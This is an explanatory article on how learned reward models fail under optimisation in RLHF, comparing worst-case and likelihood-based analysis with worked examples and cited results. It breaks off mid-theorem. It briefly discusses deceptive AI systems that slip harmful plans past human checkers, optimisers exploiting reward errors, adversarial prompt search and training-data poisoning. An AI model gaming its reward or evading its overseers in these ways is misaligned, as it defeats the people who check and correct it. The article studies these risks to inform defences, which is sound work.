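# Worst-Case or Likelihood: How to Analyse the Failure of Learned Reward Functions

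## Learned rewards, regret and two ways to ask whether they are safe

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that scores an AI system's behaviour in place of a true reward that nobody can write down. Developers of language models use them because people can often recognise a good answer but cannot state in code what makes it good, and because no team can read every answer a system produces during training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to guide the rest of training. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a central method for shaping how language models respond.

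A reward model can closely match human judgement on the kind of answers in its training data and still lead the system to behave badly, because a search for high scores also finds answers that the model overrates. Researchers can study this failure in two ways. A worst-case analysis establishes what could happen with any reward model that meets a stated condition, however improbable that model is. A likelihood-based analysis estimates the probability that training ends badly. The two analyses can reach different conclusions about the same training method, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

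### From human judgements to a reward model

The system is given a single prompt and picks one response from a finite list. Each response y has a true reward R(y) between 0 and 1. In this example, the list has 51 responses: one plain, good answer with a true reward of 0.9, and 50 worthless answers with a true reward of 0. The examples that people judge come from the training distribution D, which gives the plain answer a probability of 0.95 and each worthless answer a probability of 0.001.

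In practice, most of the judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one. The usual statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ at σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where r is a scoring function and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training searches for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt fits the data equally well, because only differences between scores enter the formula. The example ignores this complication and puts the learned function, R̂, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as R.

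The test error of the reward model is its average mistake on the training distribution:

err(R̂) = E[ |R̂(y) − R(y)| ], with y ∼ D.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use nearly the same set-up but square the difference before averaging. They add that developers can't usually observe this quantity, because comparisons don't reveal the true reward. Developers can measure how often the reward model agrees with people on comparisons held back from training. For the smaller reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, that figure was about 66 to 71% on pairs of summaries, so a reward model called "accurate" here may still often disagree with people.

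### Optimising a policy, and what regret measures

A policy π gives each response y a probability π(y) of being chosen. Its value is its average true reward, V(π) = Σ π(y)R(y). Policy optimisation starts from a reference policy π₀, often a language model already trained on worked examples, and searches for a policy that scores highly under R̂. In the example, let π₀ equal D, so the system gives the plain answer 95% of the time before optimisation.

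Now suppose that the reward model scores 50 of the responses correctly but gives a score of 1 to the remaining one, a worthless answer b. Its test error is only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. But b has the highest score, so a policy that simply maximises R̂ always picks it.

Regret puts a number on the damage. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy that training delivers:

Reg(π) = max V − V(π).

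The best policy always gives the plain answer and earns 0.9. The reference policy earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so its regret is 0.045. The optimised policy earns nothing, so its regret is 0.9. Optimising against a reward model with an average error of one part in a thousand therefore multiplied regret by twenty.

The cause is distribution shift. Test error is averaged over D, where b almost never appears, but the optimised policy produces only b, on which the reward model's average error is 1. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising an imperfect reward first helps and then hurts. They generated many small artificial environments, drew pairs of true and imperfect reward functions at random, and raised the optimisation pressure step by step. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which suggests that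 the pattern is neither universal nor extremely rare. However, that figure includes drops of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often severe failures occur in deployed systems.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that regret cannot distinguish a missed gain from actual harm, because it only measures distance from the best policy. If leaving the system switched off were worth 0.4 in the example, a regret of 0.3 would still be better than having no system, a regret of 0.5 would break even, and only a larger regret would mean harm. They propose using the switched-off value as the baseline and judging how far performance falls below it against a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Regret remains the theory's common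 measure, but the threshold at which it counts as disastrous must be justified separately.

### Limiting the optimisation

Developers rarely maximise R̂ without restraint. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that does so may exploit the reward model's errors. The simplest alternative is best-of-N: draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score,

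ŷ = argmax R̂(yᵢ), over i = 1, …, N, with each yᵢ ∼ π₀.

In the example, whether the faulty reward model helps or harms depends on N, which sets the strength of optimisation. The model does damage only if b is among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. At N = 16 that probability is 1.6%, and regret falls to about 0.014, well below the reference policy's 0.045, because the plain answer is almost certain to be among the sixteen draws. At N = 1,000 the probability is 63% and regret rises to about 0.57.

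The other common restraint is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y)/π₀(y) ),

which is zero when the policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that π₀ rarely gives. Always giving the plain answer costs log(1/0.95), about 0.05. Always giving b costs log(1,000), about 6.9. Best-of-N can never move far on this scale: its divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a bound from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which comes to 1.8 for sixteen draws. With reinforcement learning, developers put the cost into the objective itself:

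maximise E[R̂(y)] − λ·KL(π‖π₀), with y ∼ π.

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from π₀. The policy that solves this problem multiplies each π₀(y) by exp(R̂(y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, b becomes more likely than the plain answer only when λ drops below about 0.015. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with later updates, describes a KL penalty as the most popular restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

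The penalty limits the damage an error can do but doesn't correct the error, and it also holds the policy near π₀ where moving away would be an improvement. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward, adding the penalty to reinforcement learning gave no measurable gain in gold reward at a given divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a divergence the training data can support. In their theory and experiments, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more divergence gives no reliable gain, and ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3. The fit is good, but their true reward was also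 a large model's score, so the experiments tested one learned function as a proxy for another.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar deterioration in methods that drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### The two questions

Fix the true reward R, the training distribution D and an optimisation procedure, and write π(R̂) for the policy that this procedure produces from the reward model R̂. Choose a regret L that would count as unacceptable. The worst-case question is then:

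Does every R̂ with err(R̂) ≤ ε give Reg(π(R̂)) < L?

A single counterexample makes the answer no, and it makes no difference whether any real training run would ever produce it. The likelihood question needs a further number δ, the largest acceptable probability of failure:

Is P( Reg(π(R̂)) ≥ L ) ≤ δ?

Here R̂ is random because training depends on which examples people happened to judge and on the random numbers the software uses. The optimisation may add more randomness.

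A set of 1,000 reward models shows how the answers to the two questions can differ. One is the faulty model above, which overrates b by 1. Each of the other 999 overrates two worthless answers by 0.5 each, and no two models share the same pair (fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, which is enough for all 999). Each of these models has a test error of 2 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.001, the same as the faulty model. But full optimisation against any of them still picks the plain answer, which scores 0.9 against 0.5 for the overrated ones, so the regret is zero.

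With ε = 0.001 and L = 0.5, the answer to the worst-case question is no, because the model that favours b meets the condition and leads to a regret of 0.9. If training is equally likely to produce each of the 1,000 models, the probability of a regret of 0.5 or more is 0.001. This is below δ = 0.01, so the answer to the likelihood question is yes.

Neither answer is a mistake, but the yes depends on the models being equally likely. If training instead produced the faulty model one time in twenty, the 1,000 models and their test errors would be the same, but the probability of disaster would be 0.05 and the likelihood answer would also be no. Test error alone can't distinguish these cases, which differ in the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well.

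Eisenstein and colleagues trained something like a small version of this set. For each task and model size, they produced 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, using five pretraining runs and fine-tuning each five times. On summaries and on helpful dialogue, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of sixteen responses was best. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore behave differently. These results don't show how much of that difference is disastrous, and 25 models are too few to reveal a one-in-a-thousand failure.

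The likelihood question is also not the lenient one, since catastrophe can be the expected result without any exotic counterexample. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the true reward, the reward model and the environment as random, and call performance catastrophic when the average true reward falls below a threshold. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that optimises a fixed learned reward ends in catastrophe unless that reward carries an enormous amount of information about the true one. Their main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so judging one outcome gives no information about another. This is a strong assumption for a learner meant to generalise, but they also treat a case with limited generalisation and expect the difficulty to persist.

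### How learning theory already mixes them

The standard theory of machine learning combines the two forms. Its best-known definition is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) defines it, an algorithm learns a class of functions if, for every distribution over examples and every target function in the class, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a function whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance, and the ε allows for rare cases that the sample may never include. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic about the sample and worst-case about the distribution and the target.

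Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that PAC theory still focuses too much on the worst case. In their view, real data are rarely the worst possible, and PAC theory lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the distribution stays fixed as the learner collects more data. They still require the learner to succeed on every distribution, but let the speed of learning depend on the distribution. Under this definition, some problems that are unlearnable in the PAC sense can be learned at an exponential rate.

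Both theories evaluate the learned function on the distribution that supplied its training examples. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Policy optimisation changes the distribution deliberately, so a PAC guarantee for a reward model does not carry over to the policy. Tang and colleagues extend the analysis to cover this shift, and their result has the same mixed form. Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled prompts and responses, but its term for reward error after the shift covers every reward model with a given training error, including one that training would almost never produce.

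## What a worst-case analysis proves about a learned reward

A short calculation shows how much damage the shift from the training distribution D to the optimised policy's responses can do. It assumes nothing about how the reward model's errors arose, so the result holds for every reward model with a given test error.

### A bound from test error and coverage

Write Δ(y) = R̂(y) − R(y) for the reward model's error on response y. Squared errors make the calculation easier than absolute ones, so suppose that the mean squared error on the training distribution is at most ε²:

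E_D[Δ(y)²] ≤ ε².

What matters for a policy π is its own average error, E_π|Δ(y)|. Multiplying and dividing each term by D(y) turns this into an average over D:

E_π|Δ| = Σ π(y)|Δ(y)| = E_D[ (π(y)/D(y)) · |Δ(y)| ].

Each error now carries a weight π(y)/D(y), the number of times more often the policy gives that response than the training distribution does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. So

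E_π|Δ| ≤ √(E_D[(π/D)²]) · √(E_D[Δ²]) ≤ ε√C(π), where C(π) = E_D[(π/D)²].

C(π) measures coverage, which is how much probability the training distribution D gives to the responses the policy π produces. A low value means good coverage. C(π) equals 1 when π and D are the same, and it grows as the policy moves onto responses that are rare in D. If the policy gives some response that D never gives, C(π) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Tang and colleagues call the coefficient an "amplification factor" for reward error. They measure it against the reward model's training data and split it into separate factors when the prompts change as well as the responses.

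For a policy that always gives the same response y, C(π) is simply 1/D(y). With ε = 0.1, the bound works out as follows.

| Training probability of the response | C(π) | Bound on the policy's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10 |

The bound of 10 is useless, because two rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The reward model may still be right about the rare response, but test error places no limit on how wrong it could be. At ε = 0.1 the bound is useless for any single response with a training probability of 1% or less, which would include almost any full paragraph of text. A policy that spreads its choices gets a tighter bound. If it samples from a set of responses in the same proportions as D, then C(π) is one divided by the set's total probability under D, however rare each member is.

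The step from error to regret compares the best policy π* with the optimised policy π̂. Let V̂(π) be the average score of a policy under the reward model. Then

Reg(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The reward model may underrate the best policy, by at most ε√C(π*), and it may overrate the optimised policy, by at most ε√C(π̂). The middle difference is never positive, because π̂ has the highest score. Adding these up gives

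Reg(π̂) ≤ ε(√C(π*) + √C(π̂)).

If a KL penalty of weight λ restrains the optimisation, the middle difference can be positive, but it never exceeds λ·KL(π*‖π₀).

The two coverage terms need different remedies. C(π*) depends on whether the training data include good behaviour, which no optimiser can change. A developer can keep C(π̂) small by limiting how far the optimiser moves the policy from the training data. Developers who know the probabilities that D and π̂ give to each response can also estimate C(π̂) after training. They cannot estimate C(π*) this way, because the best policy is unknown.

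Without further assumptions, the bound on average error can't be improved. In the example of the previous section, the reward model overrated the worthless answer b by 1, and b had a training probability of 0.001. There ε is √0.001 and C(π̂) is 1,000, so the bound on the optimised policy's error is 1, which equals its actual error. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality whenever the size of the error is proportional to π/D, and such errors exist for any policy, as long as they fit within the range of rewards.

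Coverage is just as central in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about the largest ratio between the best policy's behaviour and the recorded behaviour. If that ratio is finite, a number of samples proportional to it is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. No algorithm can guarantee any improvement on the policy that produced the record if the ratio is infinite.

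### A reward model that passes the test and fails

We can replace the single overrated answer b with a set B of worthless responses that has total probability 0.005 under D. The reward model scores every response in B at 1 and all other responses correctly, and the best response is still worth 0.9. The mean squared error is 0.005, within the 0.01 that ε = 0.1 allows, but full optimisation again loses 0.9.

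A reward model that overrates every response by 0.07 has a mean squared error of 0.0049, almost the same as the earlier model's, but it ranks the responses perfectly, so optimising it loses no true reward. Any guarantee based only on test error must cover both models, so it must allow for the earlier model's loss of 0.9.

A stricter limit on test error would rule out this failure. For B to win, the reward model must overrate its members by more than 0.9, which adds at least 0.81 × 0.005, or about 0.004, to the mean squared error. An ε below 0.063 would therefore be enough. But if B had a total probability of one in a million, ε would have to be below 0.0009. Language models can produce so many different responses that some worthless ones will almost always be at least that rare.

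Checking such a limit is also hard. A random test sample of 100 responses has a 61% chance of containing nothing from a set with probability 0.005. For a set with probability one in a million, a developer would need about three million judged responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member.

### Best-of-N in the worst case

The construction assumes full optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the worst case for the milder best-of-N method. They fix one prompt and measure the reward model's squared error on responses drawn from π₀, so π₀ takes the place of D. An algorithm may draw responses from π₀ and look up their scores and probabilities, but it has no other information about the true reward. They measure regret against a comparator policy π*, which can be any policy worth comparing against, and the results depend on its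 coverage, C = C(π*). The formulas below assume rewards between 0 and 1.

They begin with a limit that applies to every algorithm. For any C of at least 16 that the reference policy permits, there is a true reward and a reward model with squared error ε² for which the algorithm's regret is at least

ε√C / 4.

With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that is 0.25. The proof starts from a reward model that scores every response zero and runs the algorithm to get a policy. It then picks a true reward to make that policy do badly. This reward is higher for responses to which the comparator gives more probability than the policy does, and it is scaled so that the squared error is ε². If the policy is itself far from π₀, the proof uses π₀ as the comparator.

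For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough relative to C, regret is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second term rises with N because of the coverage bound. Best-of-N can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing y at least once in N tries is at most N·π₀(y). Best-of-N therefore returns y at most N times as often as π₀ does, so its coverage coefficient is at most N and its average error is at most ε√N.

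The rising term reflects real behaviour and isn't just a weakness of the proof. For every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with three responses in which regret really is of order ε√N, up to a ceiling. With N = 100, ε = 0.1 and C = 4, their construction gives these numbers:

| Response | Probability under π₀ | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
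| Neutral | 0.745 | 0 | 0 |

The mean squared error is 0.01, half from overrating the bad response and half from underrating the good one. A single draw from π₀ has a regret of 0.75. Best-of-N reaches its lowest regret here, 0.08, at N = 14. At N = 100, the bad response is among the draws 39% of the time and is selected whenever it is, so regret rises to 0.39. At N = 1,000, regret is 0.99.

A developer who chose N = 14 would do well on this problem, but the theorem allows a different problem for each N. For N = 16, the same recipe gives a bad response that is more common, with a probability of 1/32, but overrated by only 0.4. The expected loss from it is about 0.16. Bousquet and colleagues object to a similar shifting worst case in PAC theory, but their objection has less force here because developers do choose N without knowing where the errors lie. Huang and colleagues point out that it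 may be impossible in practice to know when N is too large, especially for an individual prompt.

Even with the best choice of N, the guarantee falls short of the general limit. Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order (C·ε²·log(1/ε))^(1/3), which shrinks roughly as ε^(2/3), while the general limit shrinks as ε. A reward model with a tenth of the error would reduce the guaranteed regret by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. Huang and colleagues show that on some problems, no choice of N beats this slower rate. Their example has an infinite list of responses, each a quarter as likely under π₀ as the one before, and a comparator that favours responses more strongly the rarer they are. Sampling with a small N misses the valuable rare responses, but raising N also turns up ones that the reward model overrates. The two rates match, apart from a logarithmic factor, if the comparator never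 gives any response much more often than π₀ does, which is a stricter condition than a low average ratio.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of optimisation. It approximates the policy that solves

maximise E_π[R̂(y)] − β·(C(π) − 1)/2,

so it directly penalises the coverage coefficient that appears in the error bound. The solution gives each response the probability

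π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (R̂(y) − τ)/β),

where the cutoff τ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws N responses, uses their scores to estimate τ, and then goes through the draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. With β near ε/√C and enough draws, its regret is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the general limit. Further draws don't weaken the guarantee. In the three-response problem with β = 0.05, the ideal policy gives the good response 97% of the time and the bad one 3%. Its regret is 0.03, less than half of what best-of-N achieves with the best possible N.

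The guarantee is limited because the right β depends on ε and C, which developers usually don't know. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on regret, so an algorithm that starts well below that bound can still get worse as N grows. Some other methods of discounting uncertain scores consider a whole set of plausible rewards.

A KL penalty doesn't give the same protection, because it barely increases when a policy puts a small amount of probability on a very rare response. Suppose a policy follows π₀ 99% of the time and, the other 1%, gives a single response whose probability under π₀ is one in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but its coverage coefficient is about 101. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a KL-penalised policy can fail to achieve the ε√C guarantee whatever the weight on the penalty, and heavy-tailed reward error worsens this weakness.

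### Other ways to measure a reward model

These results depend on measuring the reward model by squared error and the policy by average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, change both measures and reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Adam Block is an author of both papers. They measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response is truly better than a fresh one from π₀, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model by pairwise error, which is roughly how often the model and the true reward rank two responses from π₀ differently.

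The change makes sense because doubling every score alters the squared error but not which response best-of-N picks. People also usually supply comparisons rather than scores, so it isn't clear that the true reward has any numerical meaning beyond how it ranks responses.

With these measures, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case performance. Penalising C(π) can then do arbitrarily worse than a simpler method, which picks at random from the top 1/M of responses by score. That method never gives a response more than about M times as often as π₀ does, so more draws do no harm. For the reward model that overrates the set B, M = 20 would restrict the choice to the top 5% of responses. B makes up a tenth of those, so the policy would choose a worthless response one time in ten instead of every time.

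However, too large an N still ruins best-of-N, and the new measures don't reflect the size of a loss, because a slightly worse response and a disastrous one both count as a single defeat. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error doesn't limit regret in average reward. With the overrated set B, for example, if every other response is worth something, the reward model gets a pair wrong only when exactly one of the two comes from B, which happens for about 1% of pairs. It would agree with the true reward on the other 99%, but fully optimising it would still lose everything. Win rate is a sensible measure of ordinary quality, but analysing severe failure requires some measure of how bad a response is.

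Robotics researchers face the same choice of measure. Their reward is often a weighted sum of features of a robot's path, such as its length and how close it comes to people, and the robot learns a user's weights from feedback. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines two common ways of testing this learning in simulation, where the true weights are known. One is to measure how close the learned weights are to the true ones, often by the cosine of the angle between them, known as alignment. The other is to measure how much true reward the robot's chosen path earns in the training environment.

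Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that either measure can be nearly perfect while the robot performs arbitrarily badly. An alignment just short of 1 does not limit the reward lost, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the robot to a very different path. Suppose a user gives two costs equal weights of 0.5. Path A has costs of 100 and 0, for a weighted total of 50. Path B has costs of 3 and 100, for a total of 51.5, so the user prefers A. A robot that learned weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would calculate 51 for A and 50.53 for B and choose B, even though its alignment is 0.9998. The loss is only 1.5, but multiplying all the costs by a hundred makes it 150. The result therefore depends on costs having no upper limit.

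The other theorem shows that, however close the learned weights come to the maximum in training, there are test environments where the robot is not guaranteed any minimum share of the possible reward above zero. In a milder example from the paper, two sets of learned weights both had an alignment of 0.98. Their regrets were 0.08 and 0.52 in one navigation task, but 0.17 and 0 in a second task with a different goal, so the set that did better in the first task did worse in the second.

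Wilde and Alonso-Mora then looked for the problem outside constructed cases, in a navigation task, a driving simulator and a robot arm that serves drinks. The average linear correlation between alignment and reward was 0.41 to 0.45. The average correlation between reward in training and reward in test environments was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for the arm. The measures therefore seem to be poor guides in many cases, but we can't tell from these averages how often they would mislead in real reward learning, because the researchers ran none. They drew 100 sets of weights at random and treated each as a possible estimate of every other, whereas a real learning method would make some errors more often than others. They also say they did not study how common the problem is in published work.

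### What the theorems are good for, and what they leave out

Worst-case theorems are most useful for finding the condition on which safety depends. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), another study of how to choose among sampled responses, similarly argues that upper bounds on regret separate out the factors that should guide an algorithm's design. Here the main factor is coverage, so developers could judge a new set of responses, half from D and half from the optimised policy. More than half of that set would come from B, and the mean squared error would jump from 0.005 to about 0.5, making the fault obvious. Retraining the reward model would then produce a new optimised policy, perhaps with a new weakness, so developers would have to repeat the check.

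The theorems also allow a comparison of algorithms that have the same information, but the algorithm with the better worst case isn't always better in practice. Huang and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. They gave best-of-N a fixed 8,192 draws and reported their own algorithm at its best β, a comparison that favours their algorithm. These are the results for the language model Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics, as percentage changes in accuracy from the reference policy, with the reward models in order of size:

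| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Caution improved results a great deal with the weakest reward model but lowered them by about ten points with the strongest. Huang and colleagues expected best-of-N to do fairly well on these tasks, because when answers are either right or wrong, the average and maximum ratios between the ideal policy and π₀ are the same. In their plot of ARMO-RM's scores for one representative question, every wrong answer scored below the best right answers, so drawing more answers could only help. They concluded that "in some cases our assumptions may be too pessimistic".

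The theorems don't establish how often training produces the dangerous kind of reward model. Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given and assume only a limit on its squared error. The model that overrates B and the harmless one that overrates everything by 0.07 are both within that limit.

Their experiments give a rough idea of how much this can vary. Across 11 combinations of task and language model, best-of-N with OASST did worse than the reference policy in nine. With each of the other three reward models, it did better on average in all 11, though some gains were within the margin of error. Four reward models are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and failure may be unusually rare on questions with a single right answer. But the same theorem covers all four, so it can't be used to predict which will fail.

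## When a possible failure becomes a likely one

A reward model can pass its test and still lead to a bad policy, but harm follows only if something selects that model or the behaviour it overrates. If the selection takes no account of harm, the risk depends on how common the failure is. Rarity offers little protection when something is searching for the failure. Arguments for worst-case analysis often don't distinguish between these two situations.

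### Reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) separates several reasons AI safety researchers have for assuming the worst case. One is that something is optimising against you. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of an AI system that wants to do harm. The system will probably find a harmful plan that all ten miss, even though harmful plans are a tiny share of all possible plans, because it isn't choosing at random.

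A failure can also be likely because most of the systems that training might produce are bad. Shlegeris takes his example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who argue that training has more ways to produce a deceptive system than a reliably well-behaved one. Training will therefore probably produce a bad system even though nothing is looking for one. If half of the possible systems were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about 50%, whereas it would be close to zero if an adversary were choosing, as in the first case.

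Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers design codes as if someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a code that survives constant spying also works without it. This reason applies only if the worst-case problem can be solved. For reward models, it can't be solved from test error alone, as the bad reward model constructed in the previous section showed. Limiting coverage makes it solvable but reduces accuracy, as Huang and colleagues found with their strongest reward model.

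The last of the four main reasons is that effort helps most when disaster is about as likely as not. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is p = σ(a − d), where a is the progress researchers have made, d is the difficulty of the problem and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. As a increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Effort is therefore about 25 times as valuable in the evenly balanced scenario. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it likely should work on better ones. The argument assumes that progress is equally easy in each scenario and that too many other people aren't already working on the balanced one.

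Shlegeris adds two lesser reasons. Many individually unlikely failures can add up to a serious risk, and people tend to plan too optimistically.

He credits Mary Phuong with a simpler division into two questions, when to believe that things will go badly and when to concentrate on the cases where they do. An adversary or a large majority of bad options is a reason to believe things will go badly. The wish for a general solution and the argument about effort are only reasons to work on the bad cases. A cryptographer can agree that constant spying is unlikely and still work on defending against it, but someone who claims that most options are bad has to defend an estimate of how many are.

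Shlegeris says he confused two of these arguments until shortly before he wrote the post. His mistake concerned gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its error. A harmful AI system may look for ways around its developers' checks, so blocking only some of them achieves little. But gradient descent, he writes, "isn't trying to kill you". If a few harmful models could get through training, it matters how common they are, because a model that training never produces can't do anything.

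One reader who reviewed the post objected that it lists replies to a sceptic without showing any deep difference between the arguments. At least in reward learning, the difference is large enough to calculate.

### The learner, the optimiser and the hostile user

Reward learning involves selection by the learner, by the policy optimiser and, after release, by users who try to make the system misbehave.

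Training reduces the learner's mistakes on the training examples but does not search for harmful errors. Where there are no examples, the learner's errors depend on its inductive bias and on chance. Harmful errors can still be common: if the people who judge answers consistently overrate confident ones, the learner will pick up the same mistake in nearly every training run. In either case, the question is how often training produces harmful errors.

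The optimiser exploits only some errors, because it searches for the highest score R̂, not the lowest true reward R. In the first section's example, 999 of the 1,000 reward models had errors too small to cause failure even under full optimisation. An error that makes the reward model underrate a bad response is also harmless. The dangerous errors give a bad response the highest score, and a strong enough optimiser will find them even though it does not search for harmful responses.

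Suppose 1 in 10,000 responses from the reference policy is bad, and a flawed reward model scores all of these above every other response. By the reasoning in the first section, best-of-N then returns a bad response with probability 1 − 0.9999^N. Suppose also that only 5% of training runs produce a reward model with this flaw. The chance of a bad response to one prompt is then as follows.

| Draws (N) | With a flawed reward model | Averaged over all training runs |
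|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0% |

Drawing more responses makes a rare one almost certain to appear, but it doesn't create the flaw in a reward model that lacks it. The overall probability of failure therefore never exceeds 5%, however strong the optimisation.

In symbols, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(R̂) · P(failure | R̂),

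summed over the reward models that training might produce. The learner determines the first factor, and the optimiser and the users determine the second. A cautious analyst can set the second factor to 1 for every reward model with a failure that the search could reach. The answer is then the share of training runs that produce such a model, here 5%. At N = 10,000 this overstates the risk by a factor of less than two, but at N = 16 it overstates it about 600 times. A worst-case assumption about the optimiser is therefore reasonable when the search is strong and very wasteful when it is weak.

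The 5% limit also depends on what counts as a flaw. If a hundred different flaws each appeared independently in 5% of runs, 99.4% of runs would have at least one. If the flaws tended to occur together, more runs would have none. The optimiser can exploit a single flaw, so the relevant figure is the share of runs with at least one flaw it can reach. Shlegeris's point about many unlikely failures matters most here.

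Selecting among training runs would also break the limit. Suppose developers train 20 reward models, optimise a policy against each, and keep the policy with the highest score from its own reward model. A flawed model gives its bad responses the top scores, so if any of the 20 models is flawed, the developers will keep a policy trained against a flawed one. If each model independently has a 5% chance of the flaw, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. No individual run is more dangerous than before, and a policy picked at random would still have only a 5% chance of coming from a flawed model.

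A hostile user deliberately looks for prompts that cause harm. If the finished system misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of meeting the failure. An attacker who tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance, and one who learns from each failed attempt can do much better. The attacker can also share the successful prompt with other people. An average failure rate over ordinary prompts is a poor measure of this risk, so developers need to ask whether any prompt the attacker could find would cause the failure. A system with harmful aims of its own would pose the same problem.

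Hostile people could also interfere with the learner. Shlegeris's list of unlikely disasters includes a terrorist joining the data-labelling team and poisoning the training data. The 5% would then no longer apply, because someone would be choosing examples to produce the flaw.

Likelihood-based analysis is suitable when no one has tampered with the learner, but hostile users or strong optimisation call for worst-case analysis. Combining the two means asking how often training produces a reward model that a thorough search could exploit with disastrous results.

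### A tiny error in the model of a person

We can answer that question only if we can estimate how often training goes wrong. One source of error is the learner's model of the people it learns from, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a particular link between what people value and which answer they pick. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) analysed how much damage a small mistake in such a model can do, both in the worst case and on average.

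In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what a person does and infers the reward the person is pursuing. The unknown reward depends on a list of numbers θ, one of which might be the value of reaching a goal. The learner assumes a human model π̃(a | s; θ), the probability that a person with reward θ takes action a in situation s. It then picks the θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable under this model. But the person actually follows a different policy π*, and their true reward is θ*.

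Their negative result, Theorem 2, applies whenever actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Take any set of recorded actions, any assumed human model and any ε above zero. Then there is a possible person for whom

KL(π*‖π̃) < ε in every situation and for every θ,

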